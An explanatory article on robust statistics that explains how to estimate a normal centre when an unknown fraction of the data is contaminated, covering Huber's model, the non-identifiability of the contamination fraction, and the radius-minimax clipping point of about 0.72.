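# Adapting to an Unknown Contamination Level in Robust Statistics

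## Contaminated data and why the best estimator depends on the contamination fraction

Robust statistics seeks estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are contaminated, meaning that they do not come from the distribution of interest. Contaminated data may be typing errors, readings from a failed sensor, records from another population, or entries that somebody planted. Classical methods such as the average assume there is no contamination, and one sufficiently bad value can ruin them. Robust methods sacrifice some accuracy on clean data to protect against contamination, and most have a setting that controls how much they sacrifice. The best value of this setting depends on the contamination fraction ε, the share of observations that are contaminated. In practice, statisticians almost never know ε. They have therefore studied how much a wrong guess harms the estimate, whether they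 can choose the setting from the data, and which tasks are impossible to do well without knowing ε.

### The Huber contamination model

One small problem carries most of the theory. An analyst has n independent observations from N(θ,1), the normal distribution with unknown centre θ and variance 1, and wants to estimate θ. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber added contamination to this picture. Each observation comes from N(θ,1) with probability 1−ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε, so the data follow

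(1−ε) N(θ,1) + ε Q.

This is the Huber contamination model, in which Q can be any distribution. It could put all its weight on the value one million, or be a second normal curve that overlaps the good data almost completely. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, plots the case where 15% of the data come from a normal distribution with the same centre and three times the standard deviation, and the resulting curve is hard to distinguish by eye from a clean one. The analyst does not know which observations are bad and, as long as Q is arbitrary, cannot work out ε from the sample either.

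### Four estimators of the centre

The mean is the sum of the observations divided by n. The median is the middle observation when they are sorted. The α-trimmed mean drops the lowest share α and the highest share α of the observations and averages the rest.

Huber's M-estimator (the M stands for "maximum likelihood type") takes a little more explaining. It is the value T at which the pulls of all the observations cancel:

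ψ(x₁−T) + … + ψ(xₙ−T) = 0,

where ψ(x) = x as long as x lies between −k and k, and ψ(x) stays at −k or k beyond that. An observation close to T pulls in proportion to its distance. One that lies further away than k pulls with the fixed strength k, however far out it is. To compute T, start at the median, give weight 1 to every observation within k of it and weight k/distance to the others, take the weighted mean, and repeat from the new value until it stops moving. The clipping point k is the tuning constant. With k infinite the estimator is the mean, and as k shrinks to zero it becomes the median. (All this takes the variance of 1 as known. Otherwise the analyst first has to divide by a robust estimate of the spread.)

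A sample contains ten observations, −1.0, −0.8, −0.5, −0.3, 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 10, and the last is wrong because of a misplaced decimal point. The first nine average zero. With the error included, the mean is 1.0, the median is 0.1, the 10%-trimmed mean is 0.125 and Huber's estimator with k = 1.14 is about 0.127. If the error had produced 1,000 instead of 10, the mean would be 100 and the other three estimates would be unchanged.

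### Bias, variance, efficiency and breakdown

An estimate can miss θ because of variance or bias. Variance measures how much the estimate scatters from one sample to the next, and it shrinks as n grows. Bias is a systematic displacement from θ that more data of the same kind does not reduce.

On clean normal data, all four estimators are unbiased by symmetry, so they differ only in variance. The mean has the smallest possible variance, 1/n. The median's variance is about π/2 times that, or 1.57/n. Efficiency is the smallest possible variance divided by the estimator's own, so the median's efficiency is 2/π, or about 0.64, which makes it about as precise as a mean computed from 64% of the observations. The 10%-trimmed mean has an efficiency of 0.94, and Huber's estimator with k = 1.14 has an efficiency of 0.92.

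A small amount of contamination can reverse the ranking. Nagy considers a Q with the right centre but three times the standard deviation. The mean's variance is then (1+8ε)/n, and the median is better from roughly ε = 0.10 upwards. With five times the standard deviation, the median is better from ε ≈ 0.026. If Q has infinite variance, the median is better for any positive ε.

Contaminants that all sit on one side also cause bias. They shift the mean by ε times their average distance from θ, which has no upper limit. The worst Q for the median also puts everything on one side, but it shifts the median only by b, where (1−ε)Φ(b) = 1/2 and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At ε = 0.10, b is 0.14. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, goes through the argument that no estimator that shifts along with the data has a smaller worst-case bias than the median.

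A cruder measure is the breakdown point, the largest share of the data that can be replaced with arbitrary values while the estimate stays bounded. It is zero for the mean, α for the α-trimmed mean, and, in large samples, one half for the median and Huber's estimator, which is the most any sensible estimator can reach. Loh calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion". It doesn't help in choosing k, because Huber's estimator has the same breakdown point with k = 0.5 as with k = 10.

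### Huber's formula for the clipping point

Huber's 1964 result determines k. He considered only contamination where Q is symmetric about θ, which removes bias and leaves variance as the only criterion. He then looked for the estimator that minimizes the largest variance over all symmetric Q at a given ε.

In large samples the variance of an M-estimator is 1/n times

V = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])²,

where ψ′ is the slope of ψ and the averages run over the contaminated distribution of the errors x−θ. To make V large, put the contaminants far out. There ψ² takes its maximum k², which inflates the numerator, and ψ is flat, so they add nothing to the denominator. The lecture notes *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (2015) put the resulting worst case in a revealing form:

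worst-case V = (clean-data V)/(1−ε) + γ² · ε/(1−ε)².

Here γ is the gross-error sensitivity (the GES of the title), the most that a very small amount of contamination can shift the estimate, per unit of contamination. For Huber's estimator it equals k/(2Φ(k)−1). Raising k lowers the clean-data variance but raises γ. At ε = 0 only the clean-data variance matters, so the mean is best. As ε grows, γ matters more and the best k decreases, so no single k is best for every ε.

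Minimising over k gives the equation

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1−ε),

with φ the standard normal density. Huber reached it by a different route, which also proves that no other choice of ψ does better. Think of a game in which the statistician picks ψ and an opponent picks the contaminated distribution F. Fisher information, I(F), measures how sharply data from F pin down their own centre, and no well-behaved estimator can have a variance below 1/I(F) per observation. The opponent's best move is therefore the F with the least information. Its density follows (1−ε)φ(x) between −k and k and falls off exponentially outside, at rate k, and the equation for k is simply the condition that this density integrates to one. The maximum likelihood estimator for this F is Huber's estimator with that same k. Neither side can gain by deviating: at this F no estimator beats the clipped one, and against the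 clipped estimator no F does more harm, because all the contaminants already lie beyond ±k. Donoho and Montanari (2015) condense the result into one line: the smallest achievable worst-case variance equals 1/I(F*), where F* is the least informative distribution.

The exponential tails are surprisingly light for a distribution chosen by an opponent. But an outlier at 1,000 harms the clipped estimator no more than one just past k, so the opponent gains nothing from extreme values.

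These are the solutions for a few values of ε, with variances in units of 1/n:

| ε | Best k | Worst-case variance at this ε | Variance if the data are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.95 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 1.14 | 1.49 | 1.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.86 | 2.05 | 1.14 |

Nagy also gives k = 1.140 for ε = 0.10, and R Documentation's *Huber's least favourable distribution* gives k = 0.862 for 20% contamination. The row for 0.10 is easy to check by hand. With k = 1.14, φ(k) is 0.2083, so 2φ(k)/k is 0.3655. Φ(−k) is 0.1271, so 2Φ(−k) is 0.2543. The difference is 0.1112, close to the target of 0.10/0.90 = 0.1111.

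### When the assumed level is wrong

To use the table, an analyst has to supply a value for ε. This value, the assumed level β, may be too low or too high, and the two errors cause different problems.

Suppose the analyst assumes β = 0.01 and sets k = 1.95, but the true fraction is 0.20. The worst-case variance is then 2.58, whereas the right k would have given 2.05. Even the median, which requires no setting, would have given 2.45. If the analyst assumes β = 0 and uses the mean, the worst-case variance is unbounded. Trimmed means fail more abruptly. If 10% of the data lie far out on one side and the analyst trims 5% from each end, half of the bad observations remain in the average and can shift it by any amount.

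Suppose the analyst assumes β = 0.20 but the data are clean. The variance is then 1.14 instead of 1.00, which is equivalent to discarding about one observation in eight. However high the assumed level, the variance of Huber's estimator on clean data never exceeds the median's 1.57. So on this criterion, an analyst with no idea of ε does better to assume too high a level than too low a one.

The criterion assumes symmetric contamination, however, and so ignores bias. Real errors are rarely symmetric around the truth, and the notes on Hampel's problem call the practical limitations of the assumption "serious". When contamination is asymmetric and ε is small, the largest bias is roughly γ times ε, which is 2.05ε for k = 1.95, 1.41ε for k = 0.86 and 1.25ε for the median. With 10,000 observations and ε = 0.10, even the median's worst bias, 0.14, is about ten times its random scatter. The best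 k therefore depends on n as well as ε, and for large samples it is smaller than the table suggests. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, reworked Huber's problem by allowing asymmetric contamination and minimising criteria that combine bias and variance.

### Other kinds of contamination

Huber's model is additive, meaning that bad observations are mixed in with good ones, whose distribution stays the same. Later results often differ from this model in important ways, using stronger or weaker assumptions.

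Under total variation contamination, good observations can also disappear. Kohl's *Asymptotic Theory of Robustness* defines the total variation neighbourhood as all distributions that give every event a probability within ε of its probability under the clean model. In effect, the contaminator can move a share ε of the probability from anywhere to anywhere else. Every distribution in Huber's model also belongs to this larger set. At ε = 0.10, the median's worst displacement rises from 0.14 under Huber's model to 0.25, because the contaminator can take observations away from the low side while adding them to the high side.

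Adversarial replacement is a stronger contamination model. In the version Loh describes, an adversary can inspect all n clean observations before changing any εn of them to any values. The bad points can therefore depend on the good ones, and the adversary can exploit chance features of that particular sample.

Other models restrict the form of the contamination. Under mean-shift contamination, a bad observation comes from N(θ+δ,1), so it has its own centre but the same noise as the clean data. The shift δ can differ from one bad observation to the next. Q is then a mixture of normal distributions with variance 1, and the analyst can use this fact. Noise-only contamination applies to regression, where the aim is to predict a response from other variables. Donoho and Montanari study this case, with clean, normally distributed predictors and errors drawn from a contaminated distribution. Contamination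 can still make a response wildly wrong, but it cannot produce the extreme predictor values that give a single point the most influence over a fitted line.

### The best possible error when ε is known

Go back to Huber's model with an arbitrary Q, and suppose for the moment that somebody tells the analyst ε. The best guarantee that any method can then give for its distance from θ is of the order

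1/√n + ε.

This is the minimax rate, which is, up to constant factors, the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve for a given sample size and contamination fraction. The term 1/√n is ordinary sampling noise, which is present even in clean data and shrinks as the sample grows. The term ε is the shift in the estimate that contaminants can cause, and it does not depend on the sample size.

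No method can eliminate the second term. Suppose ε = 0.10 and the two possible centres are 0.28 apart. The two normal curves overlap so much that a suitable Q for each makes the contaminated distributions identical. Even with infinitely many observations, an analyst could not tell which centre is the true one, so any estimate is off by at least 0.14 in one of the two cases, which is exactly the median's worst-case bias at ε = 0.10.

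The two terms are equal at ε = 1/√n, which for 10,000 observations is 1%, or 100 bad values. When ε is well below this level, contamination hardly affects the guarantee, and when ε is well above it, collecting more data of the same quality hardly improves the guarantee. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, found the same two-part structure far beyond this example. When they measure error by the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions, the minimax rate is the larger of the clean-data rate and ε.

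### What it costs not to know ε

An adaptive method works without the value of ε, and the fair comparison is with the best method that uses it. The difference in their performance is the loss from not knowing ε. Statisticians make this comparison for two tasks and get very different results.

For point estimation, where the output is a single number, the yardstick compares worst-case errors. Here the running example already holds good news. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, quote a bound for the median which holds with probability at least 95% when 1/√n and ε are both small:

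|median − θ| ≤ √(2.1π) · (1.36/√n + ε).

This matches the minimax rate. Although the median's guarantee depends on ε, computing the median doesn't require it, so in this problem not knowing ε increases the error by at most a constant factor. Huber's table is still useful because constants matter in practice. At ε = 0.05, reducing the worst-case variance from the median's 1.74 to 1.26 is worthwhile.

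A confidence interval has to account for the contamination fraction explicitly. The obvious interval is the median plus or minus the right-hand side of the bound, which contains ε. With 10,000 observations and an assumed level of 1%, the margin is 0.06. If the true fraction is 10% and the contaminants all sit on one side, the median is off by about 0.14 and the interval almost always misses θ. The median is still as accurate as the rate allows, and the interval fails only because the assumed ε made its margin too small.

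Luo and Gao therefore ask for an adaptive confidence interval, which the analyst can compute without knowing ε and which covers θ with the promised probability for every θ, every Q and every ε up to a stated maximum. The loss from not knowing ε is how much longer this interval is than the shortest one available to someone who knows ε. Always using the margin for the maximum ε meets the coverage requirement, but the interval doesn't get shorter when the data are cleaner. With a maximum of 10% and 10,000 observations, the margin is 0.29 even when no value is contaminated, about fifteen times the 0.02 margin of the textbook interval for clean data.

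## What the data can and cannot reveal about the contamination fraction

Under Huber's model, a sample can give good evidence for a lower bound on the contamination fraction ε, but not for an upper bound, however large the sample is. An analyst whose interval fails because they assumed the wrong ε therefore cannot fix it by estimating ε from the data.

### Every sample also fits a larger fraction

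Suppose 95% of the data come from the clean distribution P = N(θ,1) and 5% from some Q. Now relabel part of the clean data, an amount equal to 15% of the whole, as contaminated. The contaminated share is then 20%, and the new contaminating distribution is three quarters P and one quarter Q. The observations themselves are exactly as before. The same relabelling works for any ε′ between ε and 1:

(1−ε)P + εQ = (1−ε′)P + ε′Q′, where Q′ = [(ε′−ε)P + εQ]/ε′.

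Huber's model allows any contaminating distribution, so it allows Q′ as well as Q. Every data distribution that is possible at ε is therefore also possible at every larger fraction, and statisticians call such models nested. Because different values of ε can produce the same data distribution, ε is not identifiable. More observations don't help, because even an infinite sample reveals only the mixture. Luo and Gao point out that this rules out estimating the median's error from the data, and *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) makes the same point about regression with contaminated noise.

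Contaminants that behave exactly like good data do no harm, but using the smallest ε that fits the data can still give an interval that misses θ, because θ is unknown as well. The same distribution can be 5% contamination of data centred at 0 or 20% contamination of data centred at 0.31. (The two normal curves overlap enough for this, as they did for the centres 0.28 apart at ε = 0.10.) An analyst who prefers the smallest fraction will choose 5%. In a very large sample, the median is about 0.07 and the margin for 5% contamination is about 0.13, so the interval ends near 0.19 and misses the true centre of 0.31 if the second description is correct.

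*Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* (Liu and Gao, 2018) uses a similar construction for the harder task of estimating a density at a point. It adds a small bump to the clean density and removes a matching bump from the contaminating density, which leaves the mixture unchanged. Two different clean densities therefore fit the same data even at the same ε.

### Lower bounds on the fraction

Start with an easier problem in which the analyst knows the clean distribution completely, including its centre. Let p be its density, q the density of the contaminants and f the density of the mixture. The analyst can ask how large a copy of p fits underneath f. Whatever sticks out must be contamination, so the smallest fraction compatible with the data is

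ε₀ = 1 − inf f(x)/p(x) = ε · (1 − inf q(x)/p(x)),

where inf is the lowest value over all x. Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, define their target this way because ε₀ is the part of ε that the data determine. Take the earlier example in which 15% of the data have the right centre but three times the standard deviation. The ratio q/p is lowest at the centre, where it is 1/3, so ε₀ is 10%. A third of the contamination is invisible even with infinitely many observations.

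Much of this theory comes from multiple testing, where a researcher tests thousands of hypotheses at once and wants to know how many are false. Liu and Gao note that this problem has the same model as estimating the contamination fraction. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. P-values from true hypotheses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and correspond to clean data, while those from false hypotheses are the contamination. *A stochastic process approach to false discovery control* (Genovese and Wasserman, 2004) derives a lower bound for the contaminated share that holds in samples of any size.

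Their argument is short. Let G(t) be the probability that a p-value is at most t. A share t of the clean p-values lies below t, and at most all of the contaminated ones do, so G(t) ≤ (1−ε)t + ε. Rearranged, this gives

ε ≥ [G(t) − t]/(1 − t) for every t below 1.

The analyst doesn't know G, but with 95% probability the observed share of p-values below t is within 1.36/√n of G(t) at every t simultaneously. The analyst therefore subtracts that margin from the observed share, uses the result in place of G(t) to compute the right-hand side for each t, and keeps the largest value. The resulting confidence interval for ε runs from this value to 1.

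With 10,000 observations, 10% of them far out, the bound is about 8.6%. If only 1% are far out, the bound is zero because the margin of 1.36 percentage points exceeds that fraction. With 100 observations, the bound is zero even at 10% contamination. A margin of constant width is crude in the tails, and other versions narrow it there.

Patra and Sen build a different bound. For each candidate fraction, they subtract the implied clean part from the observed distribution and check whether the remainder could be a probability distribution, allowing for sampling noise. The bound is the smallest candidate that passes. If the data are clean, the bound is zero in exactly 95% of samples. They applied it to 6,033 genes measured in 52 prostate cancer patients and 50 healthy men, treating the genes as independent. At 95% confidence, at least 5% of the genes differed in activity between the groups, and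 their heuristic point estimate was 8.8%.

In robust estimation the centre θ is usually unknown. An analyst can still get a valid lower bound on the contamination fraction by computing one for every possible θ and keeping the smallest, since the true θ is among them. This bound is weaker than the one for a known centre. In the example with two centres, the analyst could not expect it to exceed 5%, even if the true fraction were 20%.

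### Why there is no upper bound

*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) found the same asymmetry in many other problems. A researcher may be able to say with 95% confidence that a density has at least three peaks, but never that it has at most three, since a fourth could always be too small to show up in the sample. Donoho's method is to collect all distributions close enough to the observed one to be plausible and report the smallest value of the quantity of interest among them as a lower bound; the largest value is usually useless as an upper bound.

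An upper confidence limit for the contamination fraction can be useless even when the clean distribution is known. Suppose the clean distribution is N(0,1) and the data-generating process never produces a value between 0.1000 and 0.1001. Even a scaled-down normal curve cannot fit under a density that is zero on that interval, so ε₀ is 100%. Yet a clean sample of 10,000 contains on average only 0.4 values in the interval, so nobody could notice their absence. *Estimation and confidence sets for sparse normal mixtures* (Cai, Jin and Low, 2007) gives a less artificial case, in which contaminants are normal observations with a shifted mean and the shift can be arbitrarily small. A sample in which every observation has a tiny shift then looks the same as one in which none has, so the upper limit for ε must always be 1.

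In multiple testing, a lower bound is often good enough. Researchers want to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among their rejected hypotheses. If they underestimate how many hypotheses are false, they become more cautious than necessary, and Genovese and Wasserman prove that the false discovery rate stays within its limit in large samples. In robust statistics, underestimating ε is dangerous because it makes the reported interval too short. The analyst therefore needs an upper bound on ε, but the data provide only a lower bound.

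### Assumptions that make the fraction identifiable

The formula for ε₀ shows which assumptions would help. If q/p gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere, ε₀ equals ε. Genovese and Wasserman call such a contaminating distribution pure. Nearly all observations in some region are then clean, so the clean share can be computed from their density there. Patra and Sen show that when the clean distribution is a known normal and Q is a different normal, ε₀ equals ε if and only if Q's variance is no larger than the clean variance. If Q's variance is larger, ε is identifiable only if the analyst rules out other shapes by assuming that Q is normal. Without purity or a similar assumption, an unbiased estimate is impossible, as *Dynamic adaptive procedures that control the false discovery rate* (2017) notes for a standard family of estimators in multiple testing.

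In multiple testing, the gap between ε₀ and ε is often negligible. Suppose each test uses 50 observations to check whether a normal mean is zero, and the true mean is half a standard deviation when that hypothesis is false. The lowest value of q/p is then e^(−6.25), or about 0.002, so ε₀ is smaller than ε by only 0.2% of ε. The gap is small because a well-powered test rarely gives a large p-value when the hypothesis is false. I know of no similar reason to expect a small gap with typing errors or failing sensors, many of which produce ordinary values.

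Identifiability also doesn't guarantee that an analyst can estimate the contamination fraction consistently. Cai and colleagues study clean data from N(0,1) with contaminants that all come from one shifted normal distribution, N(μ,1). The fraction is identifiable for any nonzero μ, but they show that an analyst can estimate it consistently only where the contamination is detectable. By their large-sample formula, 40 contaminants among 10,000 observations must be shifted by roughly 1.4 standard deviations to reach the detection boundary.

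### Harmful contamination that tests miss

In *Numerical Contributions to the Asymptotic Theory of Robustness*, Kohl (2005) tested whether contamination too subtle to detect is also too subtle to matter, using 100,000 simulated samples of 16 observations. Each observation had a 5% chance of being replaced by a value between 2.45 and 2.46, and otherwise came from N(0,1). A common rule flags anything more than 2.5 standard deviations from the centre, so it misses these replacements. By that rule, the contaminated data contain slightly fewer outliers than clean data, 1.18% instead of 1.24%.

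Kohl ran four standard tests of normality at the 5% level. The Anderson–Darling test missed the contamination in 93.3% of samples, Shapiro–Wilk in 93.4%, Cramér–von Mises in 93.7% and the Lilliefors version of Kolmogorov–Smirnov in 94.2%. A test that ignored the data and rejected 5% of samples at random would have missed it in 95%. But about 44% of the samples contained no replaced value, so they had no contamination to detect.

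The mean was already suffering. For contaminants at a distance a from the centre, its mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) satisfies

n × MSE = (1−ε) + a²[ε(1−ε) + nε²].

The term with nε² is the squared bias and the rest is variance. Here the variance is 1.24 and the squared bias is 0.24, so the mean's error is 1.48, compared with 1.00 for clean data. In the simulation, Huber-type estimators with four different clipping points had errors between 1.42 and 1.47, at most 4% below the mean's. The median did worse than the mean, at 1.71. Kohl deliberately kept the margin small by placing the contaminants just beyond the point where clipping starts to help. At a = 4 the mean's error would be 2.35, while the clipped estimators' errors stay at about 1.47 or below wherever the contaminants are.

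Larger samples make detection easier. With 1,600 observations and the same 5% contamination, about 80 values would fall between 2.45 and 2.46, compared with an average of 0.3 in clean data, and any histogram would show the spike. The mean's bias of 0.12 would also matter more, because it would be more than four times the mean's standard error. Patra and Sen prove that a test based on their lower bound detects contamination with a probability approaching one as n grows. This holds even if ε shrinks, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√n and the contaminants stay clearly different from the clean data. The bias from contamination also begins to outweigh sampling noise at that 1/√n threshold. Kohl, following Huber, accordingly sees the purpose of robust methods as protecting against deviations near or below the limit of detection.

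This result, however, requires a known clean distribution. When the centre is unknown, much more contamination can go undetected, because contaminants on one side can make the whole sample resemble clean data with a different centre.

### Working without an estimate of the fraction

A method therefore has to work without a reliable estimate of ε. Luo and Gao observe that a confidence interval covers θ at every contamination fraction up to a maximum exactly when it covers θ at the maximum, because the model at the maximum contains the models for all smaller fractions. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) notes that the interval must allow for contamination even if the data contain no outliers. The maximum has to come from outside the sample, for instance from an audit of similar records. Kohl cites 1% to 10% of gross errors as typical of routine data and recommends choosing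 a range according to the quality of the data.

*On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) notes that the large-sample distribution of an M-estimator depends on both the contamination fraction ε and the contaminating distribution Q, but analysts often use the formulas for clean normal data anyway.

Some procedures select an assumed level from the data, for example by taking the lowest level whose estimate agrees with the estimates at all higher levels. This can lead to a good estimate of θ, but a low selected level means only that the estimates agree, not that the data are clean. Passing a normality test isn't evidence of clean data either. About 56% of Kohl's samples contained at least one replaced value, and even if the test had rejected only such samples, more than half of the samples that passed would still have been contaminated.

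## The cost of tuning for the wrong contamination level

An analyst who cannot learn ε from the data must still choose a clipping point for Huber's estimator. In *The costs of not knowing the radius*, Rieder, Kohl and Ruckdeschel (2001; journal version 2008) calculated how much accuracy the analyst loses by guessing ε wrongly, and which clipping point minimizes the largest possible loss. For estimating the centre of normal data, that point is about 0.72. In large samples, whatever the true contamination fraction, its worst-case mean squared error is at most 18.1% above that of the best clipping point for that fraction.

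### Contamination measured against sampling noise

Mean squared error includes bias as well as variance, so unlike Huber's original criterion, it penalises an estimator that contaminants pull to one side. Large-sample theory doesn't help in choosing a clipping point if ε stays fixed as n grows, because only the bias remains and the median is always best. Nor does it help if ε falls much faster than 1/√n, since the bias becomes negligible and the best choice is always the mean.

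Rieder and colleagues write ε = r/√n, where r is called the radius, so that both terms remain in the large-sample formula. A radius of 0.5 means 5% contamination in a sample of 100 and 0.5% in a sample of 10,000. An analyst with a single sample of size n computes r = ε√n and uses the formula as an approximation, which doesn't require believing that data get cleaner as samples grow.

### The error of a clipped estimator

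Write c for the clipping point (k in Huber's formula), X for a standard normal variable and A for 1/(2Φ(c)−1). In a large sample, an observation at distance x from the centre shifts Huber's estimate by about A/n times x, with x clipped to the range from −c to c. The shifts from clean observations average out to zero and leave a variance of A²E[min(|X|,c)²]/n. Contaminants do most harm when they all lie beyond c on the same side. The bias is then ε times the gross-error sensitivity, which here is Ac. Multiplied by n, the maximum mean squared error is

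A² { E[min(|X|,c)²] + r²c² }.

Minimising this over c gives the condition

r²c = E(|X|−c)₊,

where (|X|−c)₊ is the amount by which |X| exceeds c, or zero if it doesn't. The right-hand side is thus the average amount that clipping removes from a clean observation, and a larger radius justifies removing more. For normal data the condition becomes 2φ(c)/c − 2Φ(−c) = r², which is Huber's 1964 equation with r² in place of ε/(1−ε).

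One-sided contamination can call for a lower clipping point than the same amount of symmetric contamination. Huber's formula gives a clipping point of 0.86 for 20% symmetric contamination, where ε/(1−ε) is 0.25. If the bad values may all lie on one side, the same clipping point is best at r = 0.5, which is only 5% contamination in a sample of 100. With 5% contamination in a sample of 10,000, r is 5 and the best clipping point is 0.03, which makes the estimator practically the median.

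The maximum error at the best c is A. At this c, r²c² equals c·E(|X|−c)₊, so the expression in braces in the formula equals E[|X|·min(|X|,c)]. For normal data, this is 2Φ(c)−1, or 1/A, and multiplying it by A² gives A. Kohl, Ruckdeschel and Rieder (2010), in *Infinitesimally Robust Estimation in General Smoothly Parametrized Models*, prove a version of this result for a wide class of models. In the normal case, 1/A is the share of clean observations that are not clipped. At r = 0.5 that share is 61%, so the smallest achievable maximum error is 1/0.61, or 1.64.

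### Relative loss and the radius-minimax estimator

Suppose an analyst tunes the estimator for one radius but the true radius is r. The relative loss is the ratio of this estimator's maximum error at r to the smallest achievable maximum error at r, minus one. An analyst who doesn't know r can use the radius-minimax estimator, which minimizes the largest relative loss over all plausible radii.

When the maximum error is plotted against r², each clipping point gives a straight line. The line's height at zero is the variance on clean data, and its slope is (Ac)². Harder clipping gives a line that starts higher and rises more slowly. The smallest achievable error at each radius is the height of the lowest line there. Each clipping point achieves this minimum at the radius for which it is best, and its relative loss grows as the radius moves away in either direction. Kohl proved this in general;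 the 2001 paper had relied on numerical calculation.

The largest loss over a range of radii therefore occurs at one end of the range. The radius-minimax clipping point c is the one with equal losses at the two ends, since otherwise a small change in c would reduce the larger loss.

### A completely unknown radius

If the analyst can't rule out any radius, the two extremes are r = 0 and r growing without bound. At r = 0 the best estimator is the mean, with an error of 1, so an estimator's loss is its variance on clean data minus 1. For very large r only the bias matters, and the best estimator is the median, whose slope is π/2, or about 1.571. The loss is then the estimator's slope divided by the median's, minus 1.

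With a clipping point of c = 0.718, the value of 2Φ(c)−1 is 0.527, A is 1.897 and A² is 3.597. E[min(|X|,c)²] is 0.3283, so the variance on clean data is 3.597 × 0.3283 = 1.181. The slope is 3.597 × 0.718² = 1.855, which is 1.181 times the median's. The losses in clean-data variance and in slope are therefore both 18.1%. A smaller c would increase the first loss and a larger c would increase the second, so no other clipping point has a smaller maximum loss.

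The optimality condition gives the radius r for which c = 0.718 is exactly right. Since 2φ(c)/c is 0.859 and 2Φ(−c) is 0.473, r² is their difference, 0.386, and r is 0.62, or about 6% contamination in a sample of 100. *Consequences of Higher Order Asymptotics for the MSE of M-estimators on Neighborhoods* (Ruckdeschel, 2010) gives the same values to another digit, with a radius of 0.621 and a loss of 18.07%.

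The formulas above give the following losses for this estimator, for the median, and for an estimator tuned to r = 0.1, meaning 1% contamination in a sample of 100:

| r | ε at n = 100 | Best c | Smallest achievable error | Loss with c = 1.95 | Loss with c = 0.718 | Loss of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | ∞ | 1.00 | 1% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.95 | 1.05 | 0% | 14% | 50% |
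| 0.25 | 2.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 | 5% | 6% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.86 | 1.64 | 26% | under 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.44 | 2.96 | 76% | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.16 | 7.79 | 130% | 10% | 1% |
| r → ∞ | – | 0 | – | 168% | 18% | 0% |

The mean has no column because its loss is zero at r = 0 and unbounded at every other radius. The median's loss is largest on clean data, at 57.1%. An analyst who expects 1% contamination in a sample of 100 and gets 10% has a squared error 76% larger than necessary. With c = 0.718, the loss comes close to 18% only if the data are almost perfectly clean or very heavily contaminated, and it is below 7% for contamination between 2.5% and 10%.

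The largest loss is 18.1% in squared error but only 8.7% in its square root, which is closer to what people mean by the size of an error. Kohl interprets relative loss as the extra observations needed for the same accuracy. This works well for clean data, where the clipped estimator needs 118 observations to be as accurate as the mean of 100 observations. It is misleading for contaminated data, because more observations from the same source don't reduce the bias.

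The clipping point depends little on the choice of squared error. If the radius is completely unknown, the same c = 0.718 is radius-minimax for a family of criteria, including the average absolute error. Ruckdeschel also sees the result as an explanation for why an estimator with a clipping point of 0.7 survived in the Princeton robustness study, a large comparison of location estimators published in 1972.

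### Rough knowledge of the radius

Most analysts know something about the quality of their data, and even rough knowledge helps a lot. If the true radius is between half and twice the analyst's guess, the radius-minimax estimator loses at most 4.4%, whatever the guess. If it is between a third and three times the guess, the loss is at most 8.8%. (Ruckdeschel's table attaches these two figures to the opposite factors. That must be a slip, since a wider range can't improve the guarantee, and recalculating from the formulas confirms the order given here.)

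If an analyst with 100 observations expects between 1% and 10% gross errors, the range Kohl cites for routine data, the radius is between 0.1 and 1. A clipping point of 0.95 makes the losses at both ends of this range equal, at about 8%. A tenfold uncertainty about ε therefore increases the squared error by at most 8%, or its square root by at most 4%.

Kohl turned this into a procedure with four steps:

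1. Judge from the quality of the data a lower and an upper limit for ε.
2. Multiply both limits by √n and compute the radius-minimax estimator for that range of radii.
3. Compute a robust starting estimate, such as the median.
4. Improve it with a single correction, which adds to the starting estimate the average of A times the clipped distances of all observations from it.

Kohl and colleagues' R package ROptEst does the calculations for many models besides the normal. In step 4, no observation can contribute more than Ac to the average, so the final estimate stays within Ac of the starting estimate. As Kohl and colleagues point out, the final estimate therefore has the same breakdown point as the starting estimate. In Kohl's simulations with samples of 16, a single correction was about as accurate as solving Huber's equation completely.

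Only the first step requires judgement, and the data can't replace it, because they provide no upper limit for ε. But the analyst no longer has to choose a single value, and choosing a wide range does little harm.

### Other models and more parameters

The 18.1% loss applies only to estimating location. For the standard deviation of normal data, Rieder and colleagues found a guaranteed loss of 50.5%, compared with 172.1% for the most robust estimator, the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the observations from their centre). The loss from not knowing the radius is larger than for location because the extreme values among clean observations carry much of the information about the spread, and a robust method has to limit their influence. In other typical contamination models, the guaranteed loss was below one third. In most of their models, knowing the radius to within a factor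 of three kept the loss below 12.5%.

Kohl extended the calculations to models that robustness researchers had rarely studied. The guaranteed loss stayed below 30% in all the binomial and Poisson examples. It was about 38% for the scale of an exponential distribution and about 50% for the gamma distribution.

Total variation contamination, which can also remove good observations, leaves the worst-case loss for normal location at 18%. By symmetry, it only doubles the bias at a given radius, which makes no difference if the analyst allows for every radius. For the normal standard deviation, it reduces the worst-case loss from about 50% to about 25%.

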